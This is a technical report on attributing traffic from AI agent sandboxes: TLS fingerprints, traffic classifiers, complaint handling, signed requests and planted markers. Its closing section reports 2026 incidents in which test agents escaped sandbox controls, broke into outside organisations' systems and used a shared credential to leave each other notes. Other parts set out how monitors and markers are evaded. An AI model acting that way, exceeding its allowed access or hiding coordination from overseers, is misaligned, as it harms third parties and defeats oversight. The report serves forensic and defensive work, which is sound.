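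JA4 sorts the cipher list, so it loses the original order, which JA3 keeps and which can be informative. Chrome puts AES ciphers first on machines with AES hardware and ChaCha20 first on others. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured six web agents (agents that operate a browser) and found that two used the first order and four the second. They think the difference comes from the machines the agents ran on, not from the agents. An operator with both types of host could use the order to tell which type a connection came from.

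### One browser, several JA4s

The same browser can have more than one JA4. ntop's *Is JA4 Now Obsolete?* reports six connections from one Mac running Safari 26.2 to one website. Four had a JA4 beginning t13d1516h2, and two had one beginning t13d1517h2. Safari had added the pre_shared_key extension to those two because it was resuming an earlier TLS session. This raised the extension count from 16 to 17 and changed the last hash.

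ntop calls this unexpected, but APNIC's article had already listed separate Chrome fingerprints for first connections and reconnections in 2023. Over QUIC, for example, Chrome's extension count rises from 10 to 11. ntop's traffic-analysis software now has an option that ignores short-lived extensions, and with it all six Safari connections have the same JA4. The option is off by default, and it produces codes that don't match those from other tools. An operator who wants to compare fingerprints from the proxy with fingerprints from an outside site has to know how each side computed them.

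Some systems record no fingerprint for resumed connections. According to Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint*, the field can be empty after a resumption and is always empty for unencrypted HTTP. A missing fingerprint therefore doesn't indicate a problem.

Software updates can also change a client's TLS fingerprint. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 have different JA4s because of one added TLS extension. Operators therefore have to rebuild their list of expected fingerprints with every new sandbox image.

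### The same software in every sandbox

Kang and colleagues also ran three ordinary web crawlers, 30 times each, from a single public address. Scrapy and Nutch each had one JA3 fingerprint across all 30 sessions, and Heritrix had the same two throughout. TLS features identified the crawler correctly every time but couldn't separate one Scrapy session from the next, so the researchers ran the sessions one at a time, with a gap between them, and assigned each request to a session by its time.

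A sandbox platform is in the same position, except that it can't run its sessions one at a time. If 252 sandboxes start from one image, they contain the same Chromium, Python and curl. Cloudflare notes that a mobile app, similarly, often has the same JA3 on every device and for every user. A site can use that JA3 to let the whole app through, but not to find one of its users.

Unrelated programs can also share a fingerprint, because most programs use a standard TLS library. In APNIC's table, Sliver, a hacking tool, has the same JA4 as Addigy, a product for managing Apple devices. Both are written in Go. Adding a fingerprint of the server's reply separates them because they connect to different servers, but two sandboxes that use the same program to contact the same site would still look alike.

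If an intercepting proxy handles the traffic, the outside site receives the proxy's ClientHello whichever sandbox made the request, so it can't fingerprint the program in the sandbox. The operator can still record that program's fingerprint on the inside of the proxy, but the site has no fingerprint of the program to compare it with.

One fingerprint in the JA4 family, JA4H, differs between users. It is computed from an HTTP request and includes a hash of the user's cookies, so it can separate two sessions that log in to a site with different accounts. This relies on the login cookie, though, and computing the hash requires decrypted traffic.

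### Eight bits needed, 1.3 supplied

Information theory puts a number on how far a fingerprint narrows the search. One bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one sandbox out of 252 takes log2(252), or about 8 bits. Suppose each sandbox uses one type of client, with Python in 60% of them, Chromium in 30% and Go programs in 10%. On average, learning the client type supplies:

```
0.6 * log2(1/0.6) + 0.3 * log2(1/0.3) + 0.1 * log2(1/0.1)
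  = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33
  = 1.3 bits
```

| Client | Share | Sandboxes left out of 252 | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60% | 151 | 0.7 |
| Chromium | 30% | 76 | 1.7 |
| Go program | 10% | 25 | 3.3 |

A common fingerprint barely narrows the set of candidates, and even the rarest of the three leaves 25. The calculation also overstates how much a fingerprint helps, because it assumes that each sandbox has only one client. If every sandbox can run all three, the fingerprint excludes no sandbox until the operator checks which programs were making connections at the time.

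More varied fingerprints would help, but not enough to single out a sandbox. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 different JA4s across 12 tools and the browsers of human visitors. If a platform had that many, all equally common, a fingerprint would supply 4.4 bits and narrow 252 sandboxes to 12. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, write that Cloudflare analyses more than 15 million distinct JA4s a day. Variety across Cloudflare's traffic does little to tell the 252 sandboxes apart, because platforms build sandboxes to be the same.

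### Where a fingerprint is useful

A fingerprint can reveal a program that should not be in the sandbox image. APNIC recommends JA4 for networks where the software rarely changes, such as an all-Linux network, where a Windows fingerprint is worth investigating. An operator can run every program in the image against a test server, including over resumed connections and QUIC, and save the fingerprints as a list. A connection whose fingerprint isn't on the list came from something the agent installed or wrote, or from an update.

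Most unknown fingerprints will have innocent causes, since agents install software all the time. Some agents also routinely use a second client. In Kang and colleagues' data, 14% of connections from the agent Skyvern had a JA4 other than its usual one, and the researchers suspect these came from a separate HTTP client. The operator should treat an unknown fingerprint as a reason to read the transcript rather than as an alarm.

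A change in TLS fingerprint can also expose a copied proxy token. If ses-7731 has used its token only from Python for an hour, and the token then arrives with a Windows browser's fingerprint, someone has probably taken it elsewhere. APNIC suggests a similar check for stolen login cookies, and advises looking for dramatic changes instead of keeping a list of approved fingerprints. The check misses a token copied to another sandbox built from the same image, because the client is the same. Tying the token to its interface catches that case, so the fingerprint is mainly useful where the proxy can't see the interface.

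The third use is to shorten a list of candidates. In an earlier example, an outside site didn't log source ports, and clocks accurate to one second left about eight candidate connections. If the site logged a JA4 that only 10% of connections have, each of the seven or so wrong candidates would have a 10% chance of matching, and the right connection would be the only match about half the time. With the fingerprint that 60% of connections have, about four wrong candidates would remain.

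On platforms with an intercepting proxy, all web traffic should reach outside sites with the proxy's own TLS fingerprint. If a site reports a connection from the platform's address with Chromium's JA4 fingerprint, the connection may have bypassed the proxy.

None of this evidence proves which session produced a flow. Bocharov and Martinetti say that fingerprints are easy to spoof, and some software libraries send a copy of another program's ClientHello. A mismatch can cast doubt on an attribution, but a match adds little because so many other sandboxes would match too.

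### Recognising web agents from the website's side

Most research on fingerprinting agents covers what a website can learn about its visitors. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) uses JA4 features to classify visitors as humans or bots. That distinction doesn't help on a sandbox platform, where every client is a bot. Three other studies try to identify the agent or its model.

Fayolle and colleagues set up test websites and sent 12 tools to them in early 2026, including six web agents. They matched 1,383 visits with their network and browser data, and trained a classifier to recognise the tool. After leaving out three simple download tools, they had nine tools, some in several modes, and human visitors:

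| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JA4 | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| JA4 and IP address | 80.6% |
| Browser details, read by a script in the page | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents that ran on the researchers' own machines had the same JA4 fingerprints as the human visitors' Chrome, so the classifier confused the two. Cloud agents were much easier to distinguish. ChatGPT Agent had a JA4 fingerprint that no other tool had, and always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores.

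The 99.3% figure doesn't carry over to shared egress. The IP address helped because different products used different networks, but sandboxes behind one NAT share an address. The fixed screen size that identifies ChatGPT Agent is also the same in each of its sessions. Greater uniformity among a platform's sandboxes makes the platform easier to recognise but its individual sessions harder to tell apart.

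Kang and colleagues gave six agents the same task on a test website, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and the three crawlers. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of the classifier's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. TLS features scored 0.744 and request timing scored 0.852. The network traffic of the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents was almost identical, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from TLS features.

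Timing worked better because the agents pace their requests differently. Claude sent requests quickly and steadily, while ChatGPT sent short bursts with long pauses. But the classifier needed a whole session to distinguish them this way, and timing alone scored only about 0.3 over the first 30 requests. Mouse and keyboard behaviour separated all six agents perfectly, though the test covered only one website, one set of instructions and one version of each agent. Kang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the agents change.

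*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify the language model instead of the agent. A script in the web page recorded what each agent did and when. Among 14 models running in the same harness, the F1 score reached 0.96. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another did little better than chance, so it had evidently learned how a model behaves in a particular harness. Training on several harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. In principle a site could use this method to check the model version in an operator's register, but the operator already has a more reliable record from the model gateway.

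### Inferring activity from packet timing and size

Encryption hides the content of packets but not their sizes, directions and times. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used these to identify agents from the traffic between a user and an agent service. An agent that draws a diagram, for example, first sends a text description, then makes one slow call to an outside tool, and then goes quiet. Their system, AgentPrint, works in four steps:

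1. Ask each agent what it can do, and turn the answers into prompts that make it use its special abilities.
2. Run the prompts and record the encrypted traffic.
3. Cut the traffic into short time slices, and count the packets and bytes in each.
4. Train a neural network to recognise the agent from those counts.

AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866, and recognised five kinds of activity with a score of 0.924. When the traffic also included agents it had not seen in training, the median score for agent identity stayed above 0.80. These are good results for identifying a type of agent, such as a diagnosis assistant or a coding assistant, but they don't measure whether AgentPrint can tell which of a thousand people was using it.

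Zhang and colleagues used the combination of agents a person ran over time to guess the person's occupation from 12 broad categories. The right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people. Three random guesses would include the right category 25% of the time. This is a serious privacy leak, but it is far from identifying a user. The method also depends on knowing which traffic belongs to the same person, which is what an investigator of traffic from a shared address is trying to find out.

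Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested whether traffic reveals an agent's task. Their dataset has 276,417 network flows from 3,114 agent runs, covering 20 tasks in five scenarios: building software and data products, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse. They masked the IP addresses and tried 13 existing traffic analysis methods.

| Question | Choices | Accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
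|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenario? | 5 | 43.1% to 72.7% | About 33% |
| Which type of step, such as a search? | 47 | 35.5% to 46.2% | About 25% |
| Is the run malicious? | 2 | 90.4% to 98.1% | 90.4% |

Accuracy is misleading in the last row because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a program that called everything harmless would be right 90.4% of the time. One of the 13 methods did no better than that, and seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four methods found nearly all the attacks on web applications but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, which look like ordinary programming to an observer of encrypted traffic.

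One of the better methods found 85% of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. On the example platform, which has 12,096 sessions a day, that rate would produce around 130 false alarms daily. Even for correct alarms, the operator would need a join to find the session, unless the traffic was already separated by sandbox. The researchers separated the traffic in their dataset by running each task in its own network namespace.

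Accuracy also depends on where the observer sits in the network. Scenario accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points across eight methods when Li and colleagues kept only the agents' calls to the language model, and fell by 4.3 points when they removed those calls. Many platforms make model calls from a harness outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's own traffic lacks these calls, which are the most informative part. The operator of an outside site can observe even less, because the site receives only the connections made to it.

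A more basic difficulty is what Canale and Soulis call the behavioural twin. For any agent, one can imagine the same program making the same connections to a service unrelated to AI, and a detector that looks only at the pattern can't tell the two apart. In their tests, two rules based on behaviour flagged every such twin as an agent. On a sandbox platform, real sessions can be twins of each other. When an operator gives the same task to 50 copies of an agent, each copy's traffic will resemble the others' far more than any other traffic.

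### What intrusion detection makes of tool calls

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tests whether existing security tools notice unusual agent traffic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call remote tools. Malware typically checks in with its controller through steady, machine-paced requests to one server, a pattern known as beaconing. Agents can produce similar traffic, so they might be expected to set off many false alarms.

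Sohail generated 11 traffic patterns, including human browsing, malware and several kinds of MCP use. Each ran five times for a minute under three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by a proxy, and never encrypted. Suricata, which matches traffic against known signatures, raised no malware alerts with 44,236 rules. RITA, which scores how regular connections are from 0 to 1, scored every pattern 0.

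RITA's scores of 0 can't establish much about the other patterns, because RITA also gave 0 to the two patterns that imitated malware. Sohail explains that these runs produced too few connection records for RITA to score. Sohail attributes the zeros for MCP to irregular pauses during language model inference, but one of the MCP patterns was highly regular and also scored 0. Longer runs might well give different results. The Suricata result is easier to accept, because no rule in the set was written for MCP.

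The more useful detail for attribution is that the Python client behind the traffic had a single JA3 fingerprint, which had no bad reputation in a public database of malware fingerprints. Sohail proposes that MCP clients identify themselves in the ALPN list. A sensor could then recognise agent traffic from the ClientHello, but all the agents on a platform would send the same identifier.

Put side by side, the studies identify many things, but never a session:

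| Study | What it identifies | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Agent or other tool | Nine tools and human visitors | 45.4% accuracy from JA4, 99.3% from everything |
| Kang and colleagues | Agent or crawler | Six agents, three crawlers and humans | F1 of 0.744 from TLS, 0.852 from timing |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Model | 14 | F1 up to 0.96 within one harness |
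| Zhang and colleagues | Type of agent | 50 | F1 of 0.866 |
| Li and colleagues (ANT) | Kind of task | Five scenarios | Accuracy up to 72.7% |
| Sohail | None of these; only whether traffic raises an alert | 11 patterns | No malware alerts |

### Matching one connection by size and time

An operator can use timing and size to link a connection to a session by comparing two records of the same connection, rather than by classifying the type of agent that made it. In an invented example, a site reports that a client downloaded about 481,000 bytes in the seven and a half seconds after 09:12:44, and the proxy log entry for ses-7731 shows 481,337 bytes and the same times. Few other connections to that site are likely to match on both size and timing, even if hundreds of sandboxes were using it that morning.

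The two counts will rarely agree exactly, but the operator can measure the usual difference with test connections and allow for it. The comparison works best for large or unusual transfers. It fails when sessions download identical content at the same moment or share an outside connection.

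## Answering a complaint from an outside party

The earlier sections mostly assumed that the operator starts with a port and a time. A real complaint may include neither. For example, a site may email the operator to report 400 fake registrations from 203.0.113.10 and ask who made them. The operator then has to work out the missing details, find the session and decide how much to tell the site.

### From the email to the reply

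1. Confirm that the operator held the address at the reported time. Cloud providers reassign public addresses, so this requires a dated list of the operator's addresses.
2. Ask for whatever is missing: source port, time and time zone, the accuracy of the site's clock, protocol, destination address, and details of the requests such as paths, account names and sizes.
3. Copy the relevant logs to storage that the usual deletion schedule doesn't reach, without waiting for the site's answer. The copy should include the session register, the NAT's port settings and the clock measurements.
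4. Run the join.
5. Check the result against the transcript. A tool call that contacts the site at the right moment supports the match. The operator should read the harness's copy, since an agent may be able to rewrite one stored in its sandbox.
6. Stop the session if it is still running. Cut its network access first, then save the sandbox for investigation, revoke its credentials and cancel any runs it has scheduled.
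7. Reply to the site.

In the running example, a five-second clock error left both S-17 and S-18 as candidates for port 41873. If S-18's transcript contains a script that filled in the site's registration form at 14:03:06, and S-17 never visited the site, the operator can attribute the connection to S-18 with fair confidence. If neither transcript has a matching call, the connection stays unattributed, because a background program may have made it or the join may have found the wrong slot.

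If the harm is still going on, the operator shouldn't wait for certainty. It can block the site's address for every sandbox, which requires no attribution, and finish the search afterwards.

| Result of the search | Reply to the site |
|---|---|
| One session, and the transcript agrees | The traffic was ours and we have stopped it; here is a reference number |
| Several sessions | The traffic was ours; our sandboxes can't reach your site while we investigate |
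| No session | We can't trace it yet; please send ports and exact times |
| The operator didn't hold the address then | Please contact the provider that owns the address |

The reply shouldn't normally name the user. A site that wants a name can seek it through legal process, and the operator should keep the preserved logs in case it does. Someone could also invent a complaint to find out who is researching them, so the operator should check that the sender represents the site, for example by writing to a contact address published on the site.

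### What the site should have logged

*Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (RFC 6302; Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) advises that servers that log incoming addresses also record the source port and a timestamp accurate to the second from a traceable time source. A server that uses several transport protocols or ports should also log which one each connection used.

They prefer UTC to local time with an offset, because the offset can get lost as a report passes from one person to the next. Accurate timestamps matter because some NATs reuse a port almost immediately while others wait several minutes, and the server can't detect which kind is in use. In the running example, a time accurate to the second is just enough to separate S-17 from S-18.

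The advice also covers load balancers that log connections on behalf of a server. A server behind a load balancer can log only the balancer's port, so the site has to get the client's port from the balancer's log or from the company that runs the balancer.

Many sites don't follow RFC 6302's advice to log source ports. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, an IETF draft about the difficulties this causes the police, reports that servers don't routinely log them. There has also been some resistance on principle. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (2014), a message to an IETF mailing list, mentions concerns about the RFC following revelations about government surveillance at the time.

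### When there is only an address and a date

The example platform runs 12,096 sessions a day. If 2% of them visited the site, a complaint that gives only an address and a date matches about 242 sessions. The operator can list those sessions from the host's flow records or the proxy log, but needs more information to tell which one the complaint is about.

The content of the requests is often the best clue. The site may not have logged ports, but it has the names of the 400 fake accounts, and the operator can search the transcripts of those 242 sessions for them. If a script generated the names without printing them, the operator can look for the script or for a session that sent about 400 requests.

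Text that the site sent to the agent can also serve as a marker. Many sites put a unique request ID on their error pages, and if the agent read such a page, the ID is in its transcript. Chocron and colleagues accept any piece of the agent's input that is long enough and unique within the period searched. Investigators can therefore trace some traffic after the agent's session has ended, when it is too late to plant a new marker.

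If these searches fail, the flow stays unattributed, but the operator can set an alert for new connections to the site and ask the site to start logging ports.

### Published address ranges

All this assumes that the site knew whom to contact. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, it could describe the attacker only as an autonomous agent system (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI identified itself as the operator five days later, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

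An operator can publish the addresses its traffic comes from. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two IPv4 ranges, totaling 6,144 addresses, for outbound requests such as calls to outside tool servers. OpenAI publishes a list for its search crawler, and Google has one for Google-Agent, the name used by agents that run on Google's infrastructure and browse at a user's request.

A published address list takes little work and covers any kind of traffic, including database connections and raw sockets. But rented addresses may appear on two lists, the cloud provider's and the operator's. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that little ties the operator's list to whoever is renting the machines. Lists also go out of date. A site that looks up a three-week-old connection needs the list from the day of the connection, so operators should keep and publish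 dated versions. An operator whose addresses rotate, like those at E2B, can't usefully publish a list until it gets fixed ones.

### Signed requests

HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) is a standard for attaching a digital signature to a web request. Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group, is adapting it for automated traffic. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the group's protocol draft, which was still a working document in September 2026. A signed request carries three extra headers, shown here with invented values and shortened codes:

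```
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1780304400;
    expires=1780304700;keyid="q3Vx...";nonce="Zr81...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB7k...:
```

The site fetches the operator's public keys from a fixed path at agents.example.com, or uses a saved copy. It picks the key that matches `keyid`, rebuilds the signed text from the host, method, path and other listed parts, and checks the signature and its expiry time. If both checks pass, someone who holds the matching private key signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, this does not prove that the operator is honest or that anyone authorised the request.

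A site can still blame the wrong operator if it saves every key it fetches and searches them by `keyid` alone. An attacker can then publish a key at one address, sign with it, and put a well-known company's address in the Signature-Agent header. The site finds a valid key and complains to that company, which can't notice the deception because the site never fetches the company's keys. The draft therefore requires verifiers to look up the address and key together.

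A valid signature may also cover too little of a request to show what the agent did. The draft requires the signature to cover the host but not the method or path, so anyone who captures a request signed with only that minimum can reuse the signature on different requests to the same site until it expires. A signature covers the body only if the sender adds a digest of it. An operator who receives a complaint with a valid signature should therefore check which parts of the request the signature covers before accepting that its agent submitted a particular form.

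#### Who signs agent traffic now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found only one that signed its requests, ChatGPT Agent. Six of the 30 did the opposite and used Chrome-like browser names from home or local addresses. Since then Google has started signing, though the practice is still mostly confined to hosted browsers:

| Signer | What it signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
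| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, as chatgpt.com | Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check the signatures automatically |
| Google | Some Google-Agent requests, as agent.bot.goog | Experimental |
| AWS | Requests from AgentCore Browser, if the customer turns signing on | Preview announced in October 2025 |
| Cloudflare | Requests from its hosted browser service | Signed since the launch of Web Bot Auth |

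The details come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) and Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. Cloudflare's first group of recognised signers also included Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Google doesn't sign every request, so it tells sites to keep checking IP addresses too.

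Command-line downloads from a sandbox are harder to sign, because the signature has to go inside the encryption, where only the program making the request or an intercepting proxy can add it. Git and curl don't add one by themselves. An operator with an intercepting proxy could sign all its sandboxes' web requests, but would still need an address list for other traffic.

### Why a signature identifies an operator and not a session

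Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recorded the headers of a ChatGPT Agent request in August 2025. The signature covered the host, method and path and was valid for an hour, but no field identified a session. The key ID matches the one in OpenAI's key list, as printed in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. That list has only one key, so the key would not have distinguished one user's session from another's.

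Giving each session its own key would be awkward. The example platform would have to publish 12,096 new keys a day, but the draft advises sites to save key lists and limit how many keys they accept from each list. The draft also recommends keys that represent a company or role, because a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

According to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025), AWS intends to replace AgentCore Browser's shared signing key with a key for each customer, though this still won't identify individual users. The article also proposes that signers publish a card with a contact address, so that a site would know where to send a complaint.

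An operator can trace an ordinary signature to a session if its signer logs each signature with the session ID. The random `nonce` makes each signature different, so a site can identify a single request by quoting its Signature header, without a port or an accurate clock. The header doesn't reveal the session to anyone else, and the site can't use it to link requests.

#### Should sites get a pseudonym for each session?

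A site might reasonably want to link requests from the same session. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* labels a service an "intermediary" if many different end users can direct it, and notes that a site may trust the service without trusting all of those users. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives ChatGPT Agent this label. If each session had a pseudonym, the site could block a session that made 400 fake accounts without blocking the others. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user in the Forwarded header.

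Cloudflare's *Control starts with transparency* defends identification by arguing that humans need privacy online, whereas bots should be transparent. This works well for a crawler but less well for an agent comparing divorce lawyers for somebody, because the agent's visits reveal that person's private life. Sites could exchange pseudonyms and combine the visits into a profile. Meunier and Major advise signers to avoid information that links activity across contexts. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* describes Privacy Pass, a system of tokens that verify a client while keeping it private.

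A pseudonym that differs for each site removes much of the conflict. The operator can compute it from a secret key, the session ID and the site's host name:

```
pseudonym = HMAC-SHA-256(secret, session_id + "|" + host)
```

A site can use the pseudonym to group one session's requests, but two sites can't link a session by comparing pseudonyms. They could still link visits through a login or an email address that the agent typed in. To trace a complaint, the operator recomputes the pseudonym for every session that day, which takes a fraction of a second. For most platforms, the logged signature is enough to answer complaints, and the pseudonym is worth adding where sites would otherwise block everyone.

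### Markers in content the agent reads

Signatures work only when the operator wants to be identified. The planted markers of Chocron and colleagues also work when the operator is unknown or uncooperative. The police, a platform's abuse team or another party can plant a marker by replying to an agent that accepts messages, or by leaving a file or page where they expect the agent to go next. They record when the agent read the marker, and each model company searches its own logs for it around that time. The company ranks the matching sessions, then either acts on the accounts itself or returns the candidates for investigation.

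A marker the agent never reads produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone either. The model company runs the search internally, so the party requesting it can't read unrelated customers' sessions.

The simplest marker is a unique string such as a reference code. In the tests, an exact search found every code that reached the model. Whether a code reaches the model depends on where it is placed. When a filter removed tracking codes from web responses, 90% of markers in filenames still reached the model, compared with 24% of those in the page's metadata tags.

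An operator who wants to hide can destroy such strings by having another program paraphrase everything before the model reads it. The researchers therefore mark the meaning instead. They list ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, secretly choose *k* of them at random, and rewrite the content to include those. A classifier then looks for sessions with at least *m* of the *k* properties.

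They tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages and an agent solving hacking challenges. With five properties, the results were:

| Content | Properties needed | Marked sessions found | After paraphrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
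| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knows the full list of properties but not the secret choice, and rewrites every property it finds. To escape an *m*-of-*k* search, it has to remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the chosen properties. The list for conversations had 30 properties, so an operator that could reliably remove a fixed half of them would escape a three-of-five search half the time. To be certain of escaping, it would have to remove 28.

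Removing properties also damages the content. In a conversation test with nine properties, targeted rewriting made messages about twice as long and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers. In separate runs with six properties, rewriting cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard every input that might be marked, but under one strict setting this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

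The false matches are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If a model company had 100,000 sessions active in the window, a 1.5% false match rate would produce about 1,500 wrong candidates. The strict setting, which required six of nine properties, cut the rate to 0.2%, or 200 sessions, but found only 79% of marked conversations. If the errors were independent, marking the agent twice with different properties would leave less than one false match on average and find the right session about 62% of the time. Semantic markers therefore produce a list of leads, and a unique string is much better evidence.

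In the experiments, the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The error rate for hacking sessions is based on only 150 examples, and nobody searched a real model company's logs. The method also doesn't work for agents whose operators run their own models.

If an operator runs many sandboxes under one account, a match may identify only that account. The operator then has to search its own model gateway's log for the model company's session ID or the time of the call to find the session.

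### When the visible address belongs to someone else

An agent may reach a site through another company's service, such as a hosted browser or a code sandbox, in which case the site records that company's address. Elastic, a security software company, describes a case in which an agent reached Hugging Face through a third party's code sandbox. No single operator has all the records in such a case, so each has to trace its own part of the path.

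Suppose session S-40 uses a hosted browser to post spam on a forum:

| Record | Who holds it | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Forum | The post to the browser service's address, a port and a time |
| Browser service's log | Browser service | That port and time to browser br-552 and customer key K-120 |
| Proxy or tool log | Agent platform | Browser br-552 or key K-120 to session S-40 |
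| Session register | Agent platform | S-40 to its task and user |

The third link is the most likely to be missing. The service returns the ID br-552 inside an encrypted reply, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't log it. The harness can record the ID if the browser is one of its tools. Otherwise the platform needs a separate key for each session. If all its sessions share K-120, the platform can only look for sessions that were connected to the browser service at the time, and there may be dozens.

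Some services pass along information that shortens the search. Cloudflare says that when a program on its Workers platform calls a site outside Cloudflare, the request includes the original client's address in a header that the program can't alter. If that client was an agent's sandbox, the forum can complain directly to the agent platform, although all the platform's sandboxes may share the address. The forum should trust the header only on connections that come from Cloudflare.

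Signatures can preserve more of the chain. Meunier and Major give an example in which the agent and the hosted browser both sign a request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The site then learns both operators' addresses from the same request. The signatures prove that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a later document.

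Without such headers, the main difficulty is time. If the forum takes a week to complain, the browser service takes two weeks to answer, and the agent platform deletes its logs after 14 days, those logs are gone before anyone asks for them. The browser service should therefore ask its customer to preserve its logs during the investigation as soon as it knows which customer is involved. It can do this without telling the forum who the customer is.

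Each company should also pass on the original times and its own clock error instead of a converted time. If the forum's clock may be off by two seconds and the browser service's by one, the agent platform may have to search three seconds either way, plus any delay between the agent's instruction and the browser's request. An ID such as br-552 avoids this search, so companies that resell access to the web should return one for every job and keep it in their logs.

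## How investigators reconstructed agent traffic in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. A review at Anthropic then found that its test agents had entered three other organisations' systems earlier in the year. Investigators in both cases worked mainly from transcripts and files the agents left behind. They reconstructed much of the activity, but it took weeks, and some of the evidence was missing or false.

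### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Their sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, but the agents could install software through an internal package proxy, a self-hosted copy of Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company designed the environment's controls to address "insufficient attribution or visibility" into a model's network actions, among other risks. But many research workloads (training and evaluation jobs) shared the same Artifactory credential by design, so the credential did not show which workload had made a request.

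From May, agents also used this credential to leave each other notes in Artifactory, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents all used the same login, so the only name on a note was whatever the agent chose to write.

OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about port scanning inside the research environment | Responders linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
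| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after Artifactory had failed late on 4 July | Responders found that someone had administrator control of Artifactory, took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory | OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | None until 19 July |
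| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls | Responders linked them to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | They connected their investigations |

Better attribution might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because responders already knew which evaluation was responsible. But with a list of the sessions behind the scanning, they could have stopped only those and let the rest of the evaluation continue. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluation jobs by workload, agent or task, which will need an accurate record of what each sandbox is running.

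Removing the shared credential did not identify anyone either, and OpenAI's account of the July repairs does not mention a per-sandbox replacement. According to its timeline, the rebuilt Artifactory was issuing year-long tokens for anonymous access by 9 July.

### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face had little chance of identifying OpenAI from a network address. OpenAI's agents worked mainly through an external code sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and also relayed requests through other public services. When Hugging Face and OpenAI were in touch about the intrusion on 17 July, neither knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it.

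OpenAI made the connection three days later. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its responders saved files from an account at a storage service, which the report calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026) picks out this exchange as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, because OpenAI discovered its role by asking for a precaution that Hugging Face had already taken.

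These three matches differ in strength. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, so two unrelated attackers could have held the same ones. The Organization 1 account belonged to a stranger whose password had also leaked, and others could have used it too. The hostname is the strongest evidence because it belonged to a system OpenAI ran. Together, the three matches make coincidence unlikely.

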